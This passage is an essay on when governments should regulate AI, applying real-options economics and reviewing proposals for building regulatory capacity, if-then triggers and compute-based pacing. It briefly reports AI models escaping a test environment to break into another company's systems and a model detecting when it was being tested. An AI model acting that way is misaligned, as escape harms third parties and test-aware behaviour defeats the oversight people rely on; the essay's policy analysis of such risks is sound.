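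Rinehart also acknowledges that as long as a government might regulate but has not, companies that use AI face legal uncertainty, and some lobby for a federal law simply to end it. He thinks a bad law passed to give them certainty would be worse. Still, the state's flexibility reduces the predictability that businesses want, and an analyst who counts only the flexibility will overstate the value of waiting.

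### How far benefits should exceed costs

Option theory gives a threshold for how far a policy's benefits must exceed its costs before a government should stop waiting. In the valley example, the authority learned everything at once. For most policies, information arrives continually and never settles the matter, so the government needs a rule for when to act. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived such a rule for firms and found that, under ordinary assumptions, it may be best to wait until benefits are twice the costs. Dixit and Pindyck later made the rule standard.

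Let C be the sunk cost of a policy, and V the present value of its benefits if the government adopted it now. C is fixed, while V rises and falls as evidence comes in and circumstances change. The government picks a threshold, V\*, and adopts the policy when V first reaches it. A higher threshold means a larger net benefit, V\* − C, but a longer wait for it. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) compares this to a shop setting a price, where charging more increases the profit on each sale but reduces the number of sales.

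Suppose that raising the threshold by 1 per cent reduces the present value of each unit of net benefit by b per cent, because the benefit comes later or never. The same increase raises the net benefit by V\*/(V\* − C) per cent. With a cost of 100 and a threshold of 150, for example, a 1 per cent rise adds 1.5 to a net benefit of 50, which is 3 per cent. If b is less than 3, the government gains by raising the threshold further. It should stop when the two percentages are equal:

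V\*/(V\* − C) = b

Rearranging gives the Dixit-Pindyck rule:

V\* = C × b/(b − 1)

The value of b comes from the option equation, of which it is the positive root:

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

Here r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility of V, a measure of how widely it fluctuates in a year. The payout rate, δ, is the benefit the government gives up each year without the policy, as a share of V. In the standard case, r and δ are both 4 per cent and σ is 20 per cent. The middle term then disappears, leaving 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04. Both b and the factor b/(b − 1) are therefore 2, so the government should adopt the policy only when its benefits are at least twice its cost.

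Readers can check this in the following table, which is for a policy that costs 100 and whose benefits are currently worth 100. The discount factor, (100/V\*)², allows for the possibility that benefits never reach the threshold.

| Adopt when benefits reach | Net benefit at that point | Expected discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
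| 250 | 150 | 0.16 | 24 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.11 | 22 |

Under these assumptions, benefits that start at 100 have a 50% chance of ever reaching 200, so a government that follows the rule has a 50% chance of never adopting the policy.

A policy with benefits of 150 easily passes the expected-value test, yet adopting it at once is worth 50, while waiting until benefits reach 200 is worth 56. The advantage of waiting shrinks as benefits approach that threshold. When benefits are 120, waiting is worth 36 and adopting at once is worth 20, but at 180 the values are 81 and 80. A government that acts somewhat too early therefore loses very little, and the rule gives a strong reason to wait only when a policy barely justifies its cost.

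The factor of 2 also depends on the inputs. Benefits must be 1.4 times the cost if volatility is 10 per cent, and 3.7 times if it is 40 per cent. Raising the payout rate to 8 per cent lowers the factor to 1.4, while reducing the rate to 2 per cent raises the factor to 3.4. The payout rate accounts for the harm done during the wait. A rule that would prevent serious injuries every year has a high payout rate, so a government should adopt it sooner than a rule against something that may happen decades from now.

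Nobody has measured these quantities for AI regulation, and the model's other assumptions fit it loosely. The model assumes that the whole cost is sunk, but a government can often recover part of a policy's cost by repealing it. It also assumes that V moves without sudden jumps, so the government can always act as V passes the threshold, but a disaster could push V from below the threshold to far above it overnight. Finally, it assumes that the option to act never expires; if the option can vanish, the threshold is lower. The model is good evidence that "benefits exceed costs" is too weak a test for an irreversible policy, but it doesn't support any particular multiple of costs for AI regulation.

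### Sunk costs against lasting damage

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities, sunk costs and lasting damage, which have opposite implications for when to act. Because some costs are sunk, an analyst who ignores the option to wait will recommend costly policies too readily. Preventing permanent damage is what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit" of acting now, and an analyst who ignores that benefit will recommend policies too rarely.

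He explains the conflict by asking which kind of news would make a government regret its choice. Suppose the government limits a pollutant that stays in the air for decades. If the pollutant proves harmless, the government can relax the limit, but if it proves worse than expected, even a much stricter limit will take years to work. The government would regret its choice only after bad news, so it should set a stricter limit from the start. Now suppose the pollutant clears within days, but firms must install expensive equipment to meet the limit. If the pollutant proves dangerous, the government can tighten the limit at once, but if it proves harmless, the firms will have wasted money on the equipment. Here only good news would cause regret, so the limit should be looser.

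Pindyck describes two 1996 studies in which the economist Charles Kolstad weighed the two irreversibilities of climate policy, long-lived greenhouse gases and long-lived equipment for cutting emissions, against each other. One study uses a two-period model in which more information about the effects of the gases arrives between the periods. Both irreversibilities can matter in this model, and which one dominates depends on how fast the gases decay, how fast the equipment wears out, and how much good the emission cuts are likely to do. For AI, dependence on the technology corresponds to the gases, and everything firms and agencies build to comply with regulation corresponds to the equipment.

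Kolstad's other study runs an established model of the climate and the economy for 20 ten-year periods. Society does not know at first whether warming is a "big" or a "little" problem, but gradually finds out. Only the irreversibility of the equipment matters in this study, so the prospect of learning justifies weaker cuts in the near term. Kolstad explains that temperatures change slowly, so if warming turns out to be a big problem, society can still reduce emissions a little more later. Its inability to take back past emissions therefore never constrains its choices.

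Pindyck reached a similar conclusion with different models. He assumed that uncertainty about benefits and the build-up of gases would continue indefinitely, and asked when a government should make a single permanent cut in emissions at a large sunk cost. For reasonable parameter values, he found that a government facing greater uncertainty should wait for stronger evidence and then make a smaller cut, because adopting the policy commits society to permanently lower emissions, while waiting another month adds only that month's emissions.

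Both results support Rinehart's position if AI resembles the climate in these models. Another year without a new law would then add only a year's worth of harm, and the government could always tighten the rules afterwards. Acting now could be better if a year of adoption made later control much harder, or if the new rule lasted only a year. Much of the case for waiting arises because Pindyck's models compare a permanent policy with a temporary delay.

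The models also leave out catastrophe. Pindyck reports that models which include it can favour earlier and stricter action, but only if pollution makes the catastrophe much more likely. If its probability is the same whatever society does, restraint does not reduce the risk, and society may as well pollute more while it can. In another model, where disaster follows once pollution passes some unknown level, the best policy is strongly cautious. Pindyck also warns against confusing the size of an expected benefit with the uncertainty around it. A chance of catastrophe increases both. Anyone who cites uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait must therefore also count any reduction in the risk of catastrophe among the benefits of acting.

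In 2006, Pindyck declined to choose between early and late action on climate change. Studies that ignored catastrophe gave some support for going slowly. Those that included it favoured stricter policy, but they assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence. His assessment of climate research may well be out of date, but the difficulty he described applies to AI almost unchanged.

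### Options inside a regulation

Not all policy analysts who apply real options to AI conclude that governments should wait. In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider how a government should appraise a proposed AI rule when the costs and benefits are highly uncertain and the harm might be "near-existential". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for such a rule. They discuss several alternatives, including breakeven analysis, real options and the precautionary principle, which favours caution when serious harm is possible but unproven.

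Breakeven analysis calculates how much a rule must reduce the probability of harm to justify its cost. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion and might avert a disaster costing $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. An official who also applied the Dixit-Pindyck factor of 2 would require a reduction of 0.4 points. But nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 points from 0.4, so for the gravest risks the option premium matters less than ignorance about the probability.

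Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and design regulation that they can change later. They treat a regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. This approach requires the government to monitor how the rule performs and reconsider its decision when new evidence arrives. Rinehart, by contrast, mainly considers the option to delay. A government gives up that option when it acts, but it must adopt a rule to gain the option of abandoning it.

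The licensing law from the earlier example was worth 15 if passed at once and 30 if the government waited, because passing it led to a loss of 50 if AI proved harmless. Suppose the government can repeal the law as soon as it learns that AI is harmless, and so avoid the loss. Passing the law now is then worth 10 + ½ × 60 = 40, so the government should act. Even if repeal removes only part of the loss, acting now is better than waiting as long as the remaining loss is below 20.

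Some opponents of early regulation also see value in rules that expire. An article in Lawfare recommends that legislators limit how long their laws last, though it adds that doing nothing may be best. An expiry date lowers the sunk cost of a rule only if firms expect the rule to end. A company that expects parliament to renew a two-year licensing law will move its laboratory abroad just as it would under a permanent one. The combination that Gibson and Tang recommend is attractive in principle, but it requires a government that can monitor AI and is willing to admit mistakes, which would be hard for the agencies that Rinehart distrusts.

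### Will the power still work later?

The whole case for waiting assumes that a government that delays using its authority will still be able to use it later. Rinehart's critics say that the risks are too great and the pace of change too fast for delay. He replies that robust legal tools already exist, that the federal government rather than the states should deal with speculative risks, and that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. But detecting a risk helps only if the government can still act on it.

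Supporters have reasonable grounds for the premise, because the powers they rely on are general and do not become obsolete when a particular technology does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which describes itself as "a defense of doing less", argues that the common law, the body of principles that judges develop case by case, can govern future technologies because it is general, stable and adaptable. For example, a fraudulent letter is still fraud if a machine writes it. Courts also do not need to predict how AI will develop, since they judge harms that have already happened. Agencies have used these powers against large companies, as the Meta and Rite Aid cases show.

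The case for waiting can also hold when acting later is harder than acting now. *Lectures on Real Options* (Pindyck, 2008) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected net present value of $300, while waiting and building only if the price rises has one of $386. Waiting remains the better choice as long as building next year costs less than $990, almost a quarter more than today. By the same reasoning, a government could do well to wait even if regulating AI will be somewhat harder in a few years.

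The objection to waiting is that later regulation might be far harder, or impossible, and that having legal powers on paper does little to show otherwise. Enforcement can be slow even when the government's authority is beyond doubt. The Justice Department brought its antitrust case against Google in 2020, won a ruling in 2024 and obtained a decision on remedies in 2025. *Regulating Yesterday's Market*, published by The Daily Economy, recounts that language models had meanwhile begun to change how people search for information. A supporter of waiting can fairly answer that a detailed statute passed in 2020 would have aged just as badly. But the example makes it hard to assume that a government can use its existing powers at short notice.

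Some critics share much of the optimism about AI but reject Rinehart's premise that governments already have the option to regulate later. *Radical Optionality* assumes that the benefits of very powerful AI will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. It also assumes that institutions capable of governing AI take a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may have too little time left to prepare. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly wants governments to establish regulators and give them powers in advance, then adjust their functions as evidence comes in. On this view, governments have to spend money and effort beforehand to have the option to regulate later.

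Gradual disempowerment is an especially hard case for the reserve powers. Courts and consumer agencies act when someone has broken a law or sold a defective product. An employer who replaces clerks with a reliable AI system, or a minister who takes its advice, has usually done neither. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose their influence through millions of such lawful decisions, none of which would give a court or agency grounds to intervene. A new statute could provide those grounds, but passing one takes political leverage, which people would also be losing. The Meta and Rite Aid cases show that existing powers work today against familiar wrongs. Rinehart was arguing about state bills in a single legislative season, and his premise is plausible over so short a period. Extending it to ten or twenty years of deepening dependence on AI would require evidence that those two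 cases cannot provide.

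## The case for building the capacity to act first

Governments could also build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding whether to use it. Supporters of this approach agree with Rinehart that strict rules for AI would be premature today, but they want governments to start paying now for the staff, information and legal powers those rules would need. The fullest statement of this position is *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI.

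### Why preparation would have to start now

*Radical Optionality* rests on four assumptions. Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee the technology, because it would have military as well as civilian uses, and that competent oversight takes years to build. An online preview listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version keeps this only as a rough rule of thumb, and the argument doesn't depend on it, because a pessimist also has good reason to want a competent regulator.

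Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that legislators predict technology badly. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But they think a government has little authority in reserve until someone has recruited experts, set up secure ways to test models and drafted flexible powers.

Winter and Bullock also think institutions tend to notice exponential growth too late. The International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. If setting up an agency took three years, an industry growing at that rate would roughly double in size before the agency opened. Winter and Bullock don't document how long comparable agencies took to become competent, though. Their best evidence for long lead times is that the United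 States and the European Union are already struggling to fill important AI posts.

They call the strategy radical because they want governments to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. Even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the other 5 per cent justifies it many times over. At those odds, a programme that cost $1 billion would break even if success were worth $20 billion, which is very little compared with the value of an industrial revolution. But the same reasoning would justify almost any measure with some chance of helping, so governments cannot use it to choose between measures. They need to choose because experts and political capital are scarcer than money. An expert who spends a year reading company reports, for example, cannot spend that year testing models.

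### What governments would buy

Winter and Bullock recommend measures that cost companies little. They don't give a timetable for each one, so the times in this table are inferences from their descriptions of the work.

| Measure | Part of the capacity to act | Time to build | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency duties | Information | Months for the first reports, longer to learn to use them | Some staff time at companies, some risk to trade secrets |
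| Whistleblower protection | Information | Immediate once a law is in force | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaked secrets |
| Government hiring | Expertise | Years | Public money, mainly salaries |
| Testing of models | Information and expertise | Years | Public money |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Legal authority | Quick to change once the agency has the power | Less control by elected legislators |
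| Security of model weights | Technical means | Probably years | Public money for standards, security spending by companies |

Some of these measures, such as reporting requirements, would take companies little effort. The Biden administration proposed that companies building the most advanced systems report the results of safety tests and how they protect their models. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI. These reports go privately to an agency, so they can contain sensitive details. Transparency rules make companies publish information, which lets outside researchers study it but may expose trade secrets. Winter and Bullock want both kinds of requirement, followed by independent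 audits.

Whistleblower protection matters because a company can endanger the public without breaking any law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model lawfully and without warning. An employee who reports a danger but no lawbreaking may have no protection against dismissal. American railway workers are already protected when they report any hazardous condition, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would give AI employees similar protection.

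Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important measure. Private employers can pay many times a government salary, but more government funding still helps. Bullock (2026) credits the early successes of Britain's AI Security Institute partly to its funding, which is ten times that of its American counterpart. The essay also suggests a reserve corps of private-sector experts, which would cost little until the government called on it in an emergency.

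A statute's definition of the models it covers can go out of date within months. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. The legislature would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster.

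A government can control a trained model only if the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Winter and Bullock want detailed federal security standards and would make compliance a condition of government grants and contracts.

They also warn against giving up options through deregulation. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with federal ones soon.

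None of these measures does much for political leverage, and most of them concern a few developers of very advanced models. A ministry could read every safety report and still not know that its benefits office can no longer run without AI. To prepare for gradual disempowerment, governments would also need records of where AI makes decisions, and staff who could still do the work without it. This would be expensive, because the government would have to keep paying people to practise work that AI could do more cheaply.

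### When preparation is a real option

A government could spend years on reports and committees without becoming any more able to act. A test from the business strategy literature distinguishes such a delay from a real option. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, cites Adner and Levinthal for the view that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision to make later.

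Tewari applies this to firms that are considering AI. A firm can deploy AI fully now, wait, or run a pilot, a small trial that earns nothing directly but teaches the firm how to use the technology. In the next period, the firm sees how good AI has become and decides whether to deploy it then. Let M be the quality of AI in that period, k the firm's own skill in using it, and I the sunk cost of deployment. With the importance of the task set at 1, deployment earns k × M. A pilot costs p and raises k by ℓ. Where E is the expected value and β the discount factor, the two cautious choices are worth:

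Waiting = β × E[max(kM − I, 0)]

Pilot = β × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)] − p

The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds to the value of the later decision. In Tewari's example, the firm's skill (k) is 0.8, deployment costs 2 (I), and the pilot costs 0.12 (p) and raises skill by 0.4 (ℓ). A firm that has only waited will deploy if the quality of AI (M) is above 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 equals the cost of deployment. A firm that has run the pilot has a skill of 1.2, so it will deploy if M is above about 1.7. If M is 1 today and its expected value next period is 1.8, waiting is worth 0.014 and the pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost. The firm could pay up to about 0.22 for the pilot before waiting became the better choice.

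Now suppose the decision is whether to regulate strictly, M is the harm that regulation would prevent, and k is the government's skill at regulating. An unprepared government should act only when the harm is very large, because its intervention will be clumsy, while a prepared one can usefully act against smaller harms. Unlike waiting, preparation therefore lowers the level of harm at which intervention is worthwhile.

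In the model, preparation is the wrong choice if a system deployed today can capture more than about 48 per cent of later progress in AI. At 80 per cent, deploying now is worth 0.358, three times as much as the pilot. At 20 per cent, deploying now loses 0.098. By analogy, a law that adapts well to new technology may be better than preparation alone, which supports Gibson and Tang's case for regulation that governments can revise.

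Tewari is an investor in AI companies, and he chose his numbers to illustrate the theory. He also assumes that a firm loses no skill while it waits. If a government would lose skill while waiting, preparation that prevented the loss would be worth more than the model implies.

Radical optionality meets some of Adner and Levinthal's conditions better than others. The possible loss is limited, because a government can cancel a testing programme or a reporting duty that proves useless. The right to act is less secure, because an agency that discovered a dangerous model would know more than it does today but might still need a new law to stop the model's release. Winter and Bullock deliberately do not ask for wider emergency powers, and they say little about what should prompt a government to act. A reader commenting on Bullock's article approved of separating building capacity from using it,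 but thought deciding when to use it was the harder problem.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

One solution is an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules but don't specify the conditions. For gradual disempowerment, a law might require each ministry to run its main services without AI for one week a year, and to rehire staff if it failed. Legislators would then make the difficult decision while they still had the leverage, and the ministry would know in advance what would happen if it failed.

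The hard part is deciding what evidence should trigger action. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen point out that the main frameworks for governing AI allow for changes but don't specify what information should lead to them. For example, the European Union can add uses of AI to its list of high-risk systems, but it is unclear what it would have to learn first. They see some advantage in this, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But regulators often postpone decisions until they have enough proof, and by then intervention may cost more or achieve less. Lockdowns, for example, work best before a disease has spread widely, when officials know least about it.

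Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of a safety test. They argue that when harm spreads between connected systems, the damage from delay often multiplies while the burden of early action only adds up. If a harm of 1 doubles every month, it reaches 64 after six months, while a precaution with a burden of 1 a month adds up to 6. This supports an early trigger for AI in power grids or financial markets. It would also support an early trigger for gradual disempowerment if losses of influence reinforced each other as Kulveit and colleagues expect, but nobody has measured how fast that happens.

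Some AI companies have set triggers for themselves. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, it will pause development until it has better controls. In July 2026, it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when she wrote. A pledge is weak if the company that made it also decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

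Competition weakens it further. Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. She also describes tests of a later OpenAI model, Astra, which recognized about half the time that it was in a test. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. If a model may behave well only when it detects a test, a good result is poor evidence of safety. A public trigger should therefore use some evidence that the model cannot easily influence, such as incidents outside the laboratory, and somebody other than the developer should make the final judgement.

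### A brake for later use

Many people who build AI also want governments to prepare. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures at a later count. They write that society may need "the option to buy time" if companies automate AI research and progress becomes too fast to understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. The signatories include Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

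The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turn to governments because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem in its title. A government could hold every company to the same rules and check that each follows them.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count in which the letter's signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's, including DeepMind. The letter is good evidence of concern among senior researchers, but it doesn't show what most employees think. Mowshowitz also expects AI employees to lose leverage over their companies as time passes, which would make the letter a case of people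 acting while they still can.

The signatories leave open what the tools would be. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means, and predicts that policymakers will hastily adopt a flawed version unless somebody designs a better one now. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. They would consider starting with the United States alone, because Chinese companies would then have less advanced American technology to copy or steal.

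*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) makes the most concrete of these proposals. Companies would first disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then have to shift some of that power from research on more capable AI to other uses. In one example, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Like Tewari's pilot, the disclosures cost relatively little and make it possible to enforce a limit later. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

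Such a limit would do less to address gradual disempowerment. As Rodriguez points out, businesses could keep finding new uses for the AI they already have, so people could keep losing jobs and influence to existing systems even as the development of better ones slowed.

### Misuse, politics and lack of time

Libertarians may object that a government with new regulatory powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock and Winter reply that most of their measures provide information and expertise, which are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can oversee the agencies. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate precisely.

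Winter and Bullock take more seriously the danger that a government might use control over AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use against Anthropic powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies, because of the company's position in a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They therefore leave emergency powers out of their programme, and they suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

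Withholding expertise from a government doesn't stop it from intervening. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules and little transparency, and that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that the alternative to competent regulation may be clumsy regulation. But their caution about emergency powers makes the option harder to use. A narrow emergency power that applies only after a pre-agreed trigger might be a reasonable compromise.

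Politicians may also take control of the agencies that hold the expertise. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, so the president can now remove its members at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to oversee agencies, which is no protection if the pressure comes from the White House.

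A better safeguard is to avoid concentrating the capacity in one agency. State laws, published reports, independent auditors and foreign institutes could continue to work if a president took over a federal regulator. They could not fully replace it. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally cannot handle the most sensitive information securely. Congress could also help. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 midterm elections, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. Without the president's agreement, however, supporters would need two thirds of each house to pass these measures.

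The most serious objection is that these measures may be too weak if danger is near. Mowshowitz reprints criticism of the open letter from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that security measures and oversight will be futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. Soares wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop. Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but thinks many fewer people would have signed the letter. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that people who favour stricter rules should support radical optionality because its measures are more likely to become law. This is sound advice unless legislators treat a reporting law as a substitute for stronger action.

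Building capacity first may be politically realistic and still take too long. If competent institutions take three years to build and a dangerous system arrives in two, the preparation will come too late. In that case, the long lead times that make Winter and Bullock want to start now would also be a reason to restrict AI early, even crudely. Larsen and Dean think the year their cap might gain most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put stronger controls in place. Gradual disempowerment might allow more time, because people would lose influence over years.

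## Whether the prospect of learning justifies more caution now

Supporters of all three positions expect to know more about AI in a few years, but they disagree about what this means for decisions today. In the valley example, the prospect of learning more was a reason to hold back, because a survey is useless once the valley is under water. Economists have known since 1980 that expecting to know more later justifies more caution now only under certain conditions.

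The claim is also only about the extra caution that the prospect of learning justifies. Two countries might have identical fears about AI, but one will get good evidence in ten years and the other never will. Both may have excellent reasons for caution, such as the size of the expected harm. The question is whether the country that expects evidence should be more cautious.

### When evidence makes flexibility more valuable

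Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general test for whether the prospect of better evidence justifies more caution now. Let x₁ be today's decision, measured so that a higher x₁ leaves more freedom later, and let p be what society believes about the harm when it decides again. J(x₁, p) is the best result society can then expect, and J′ is the rate at which that result improves as x₁ rises. The prospect of better evidence calls for a higher x₁ if J′ is convex in p and a lower x₁ if J′ is concave. If J′ is neither, the answer depends on the particular evidence.

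A function is convex if its average value at any two points is at least as high as its value halfway between them. Evidence may move a planner who now thinks a harm 50 per cent likely to 10 or 90 per cent, but the planner can't know in advance which. If J′ is convex, freedom is worth at least as much on average at 10 and 90 per cent as at 50 per cent, so the planner should keep at least as much of it as if no evidence were expected. If J′ is concave, the planner should keep at most that much.

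Epstein's example is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways. The planner can pave more later but can never restore a farm. In the second period, sparing one more hectare is therefore worth

max(0, expected value as farmland − expected value as highway)

The value cannot fall below zero, because the planner can still pave the hectare later. This makes the function convex. Suppose the difference will be 6 if food becomes scarce and −4 if traffic grows, with equal probability. Without evidence, the planner goes by the average, so sparing the hectare is worth 1. With evidence, the planner keeps it in the first case and paves it in the second, so sparing it is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3, three times as much.

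Now suppose the difference will be either 6 or 2. The planner will keep the hectare whatever the evidence shows, so keeping it is worth 4 with or without the evidence. Evidence strengthens the case for restraint only if it might change what the planner wants to do with the land. Similarly, a study of AI in schools gives a government no extra reason to hold back now if every possible result would lead to the same policy.

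An all-or-nothing choice like the dam always passes Epstein's test, because evidence is useless after the irreversible step but may be useful if the step hasn't been taken. The effect of learning is harder to predict when the step can be partial. Epstein found that if a household will soon learn more about its investments, it can respond by spending less now, but it can also respond by spending more, even though it cannot get back money it has spent. He found the same ambiguity for a firm choosing how much to invest. Governments mostly adopt AI in partial steps, office by office, so the dam is a poor guide to what they should do.

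### The climate counterexample

Advisers on climate policy commonly took the irreversibility effect as a reason to cut emissions sooner. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They derived their own condition, which depends on whether the irreversibility constraint binds, that is, whether society would ever want to take back gas it has emitted.

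A small model shows why this matters. Society emits e₁ now and e₂ later, and all the gas stays in the air. In each period the first unit of emissions is worth 10, and each further unit is worth one less than the one before. At the end, one more unit of gas does damage of θ × (e₁ + e₂), where θ is the severity of warming. Society can cut later emissions to zero but no further. As long as it does not reach zero, the damage from emitting one more unit today is

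θ/(1 + θ) × (e₁ + 10)

The fraction θ/(1 + θ) grows more slowly than θ because society cuts later emissions more if the problem proves worse. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the fraction averages ¼ for a society that will learn which it is, compared with ⅓ for a society that never learns and has to plan for θ = ½. Today's emissions are therefore less harmful on average to a society that will learn, so it should emit more now than one that will not.

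The table gives the best current emissions in this case and in two variations. In the last row, cleaner technology has made later emissions less useful, so the first unit is worth only 4.

| Severity (θ) | Emissions now, no learning | Emissions now, with learning | When society would want to take gas back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 | 6 | Never |
| 0 (three chances in four) or 2 (one in four) | 5 | 6.7 | Only after bad news |
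| ½ or 1½, equally likely; later emissions less useful | 5 | 4.9 | After bad news, and even without news |

In the first row, society responds to bad news by cutting later emissions to 2, so it never reaches the limit of zero. In the second row, society would wish it had emitted less if the news were bad, but the prospect of learning still justifies higher emissions because good news is three times as likely. The prospect of learning justifies more restraint only in the last row. Without news, this society would emit nothing later and would still regret some of its earlier emissions. If it learned that warming is mild, it could use some of the room for later emissions that restraint had left, so the prospect of learning makes restraint slightly more valuable.

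Permanent harm is therefore not enough for the prospect of learning to justify more caution now. The constraint must also be able to bind, and even then the good cases may outweigh the bad ones. In this model, learning cannot weaken the case for restraint if the constraint would bind without any news.

In a working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph also added learning to an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information justified smaller emission cuts in the near term. Times Higher Education reported this as a finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging, which is a different claim. In the first row of the table, learning raises the best level of emissions from 5 to 6, which is still a large cut from the 10 that a society ignoring warming would emit.

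For AI, the answer depends on what a government would do after bad news. If it would merely stop expanding its use of AI, it resembles the society in the first row, and the prospect of evidence is a reason to adopt somewhat more now. If it would want to remove AI from services that could no longer run without it, the constraint binds. Kulveit and colleagues expect this second case, so their argument meets the minimum condition for the irreversibility effect. This doesn't show that the effect is large, or that it outweighs the value of adoption if the news is good.

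*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to the traditional view, finding that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize. For example, it holds whenever information is worth more to a society with more flexibility, which is close to what Fisher and Hanemann suspected about pollution control. But it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, so whether it holds depends on preferences as well as constraints.

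### How preferences change the answer

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, examined those preferences. In their model, people use a good that may cause damage later, and scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. They found that scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′)

Here u is the utility people get from consumption, and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. The left side is prudence, which measures how strongly an uncertain future makes people save. The bracket on the right is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence must be more than twice absolute risk aversion.

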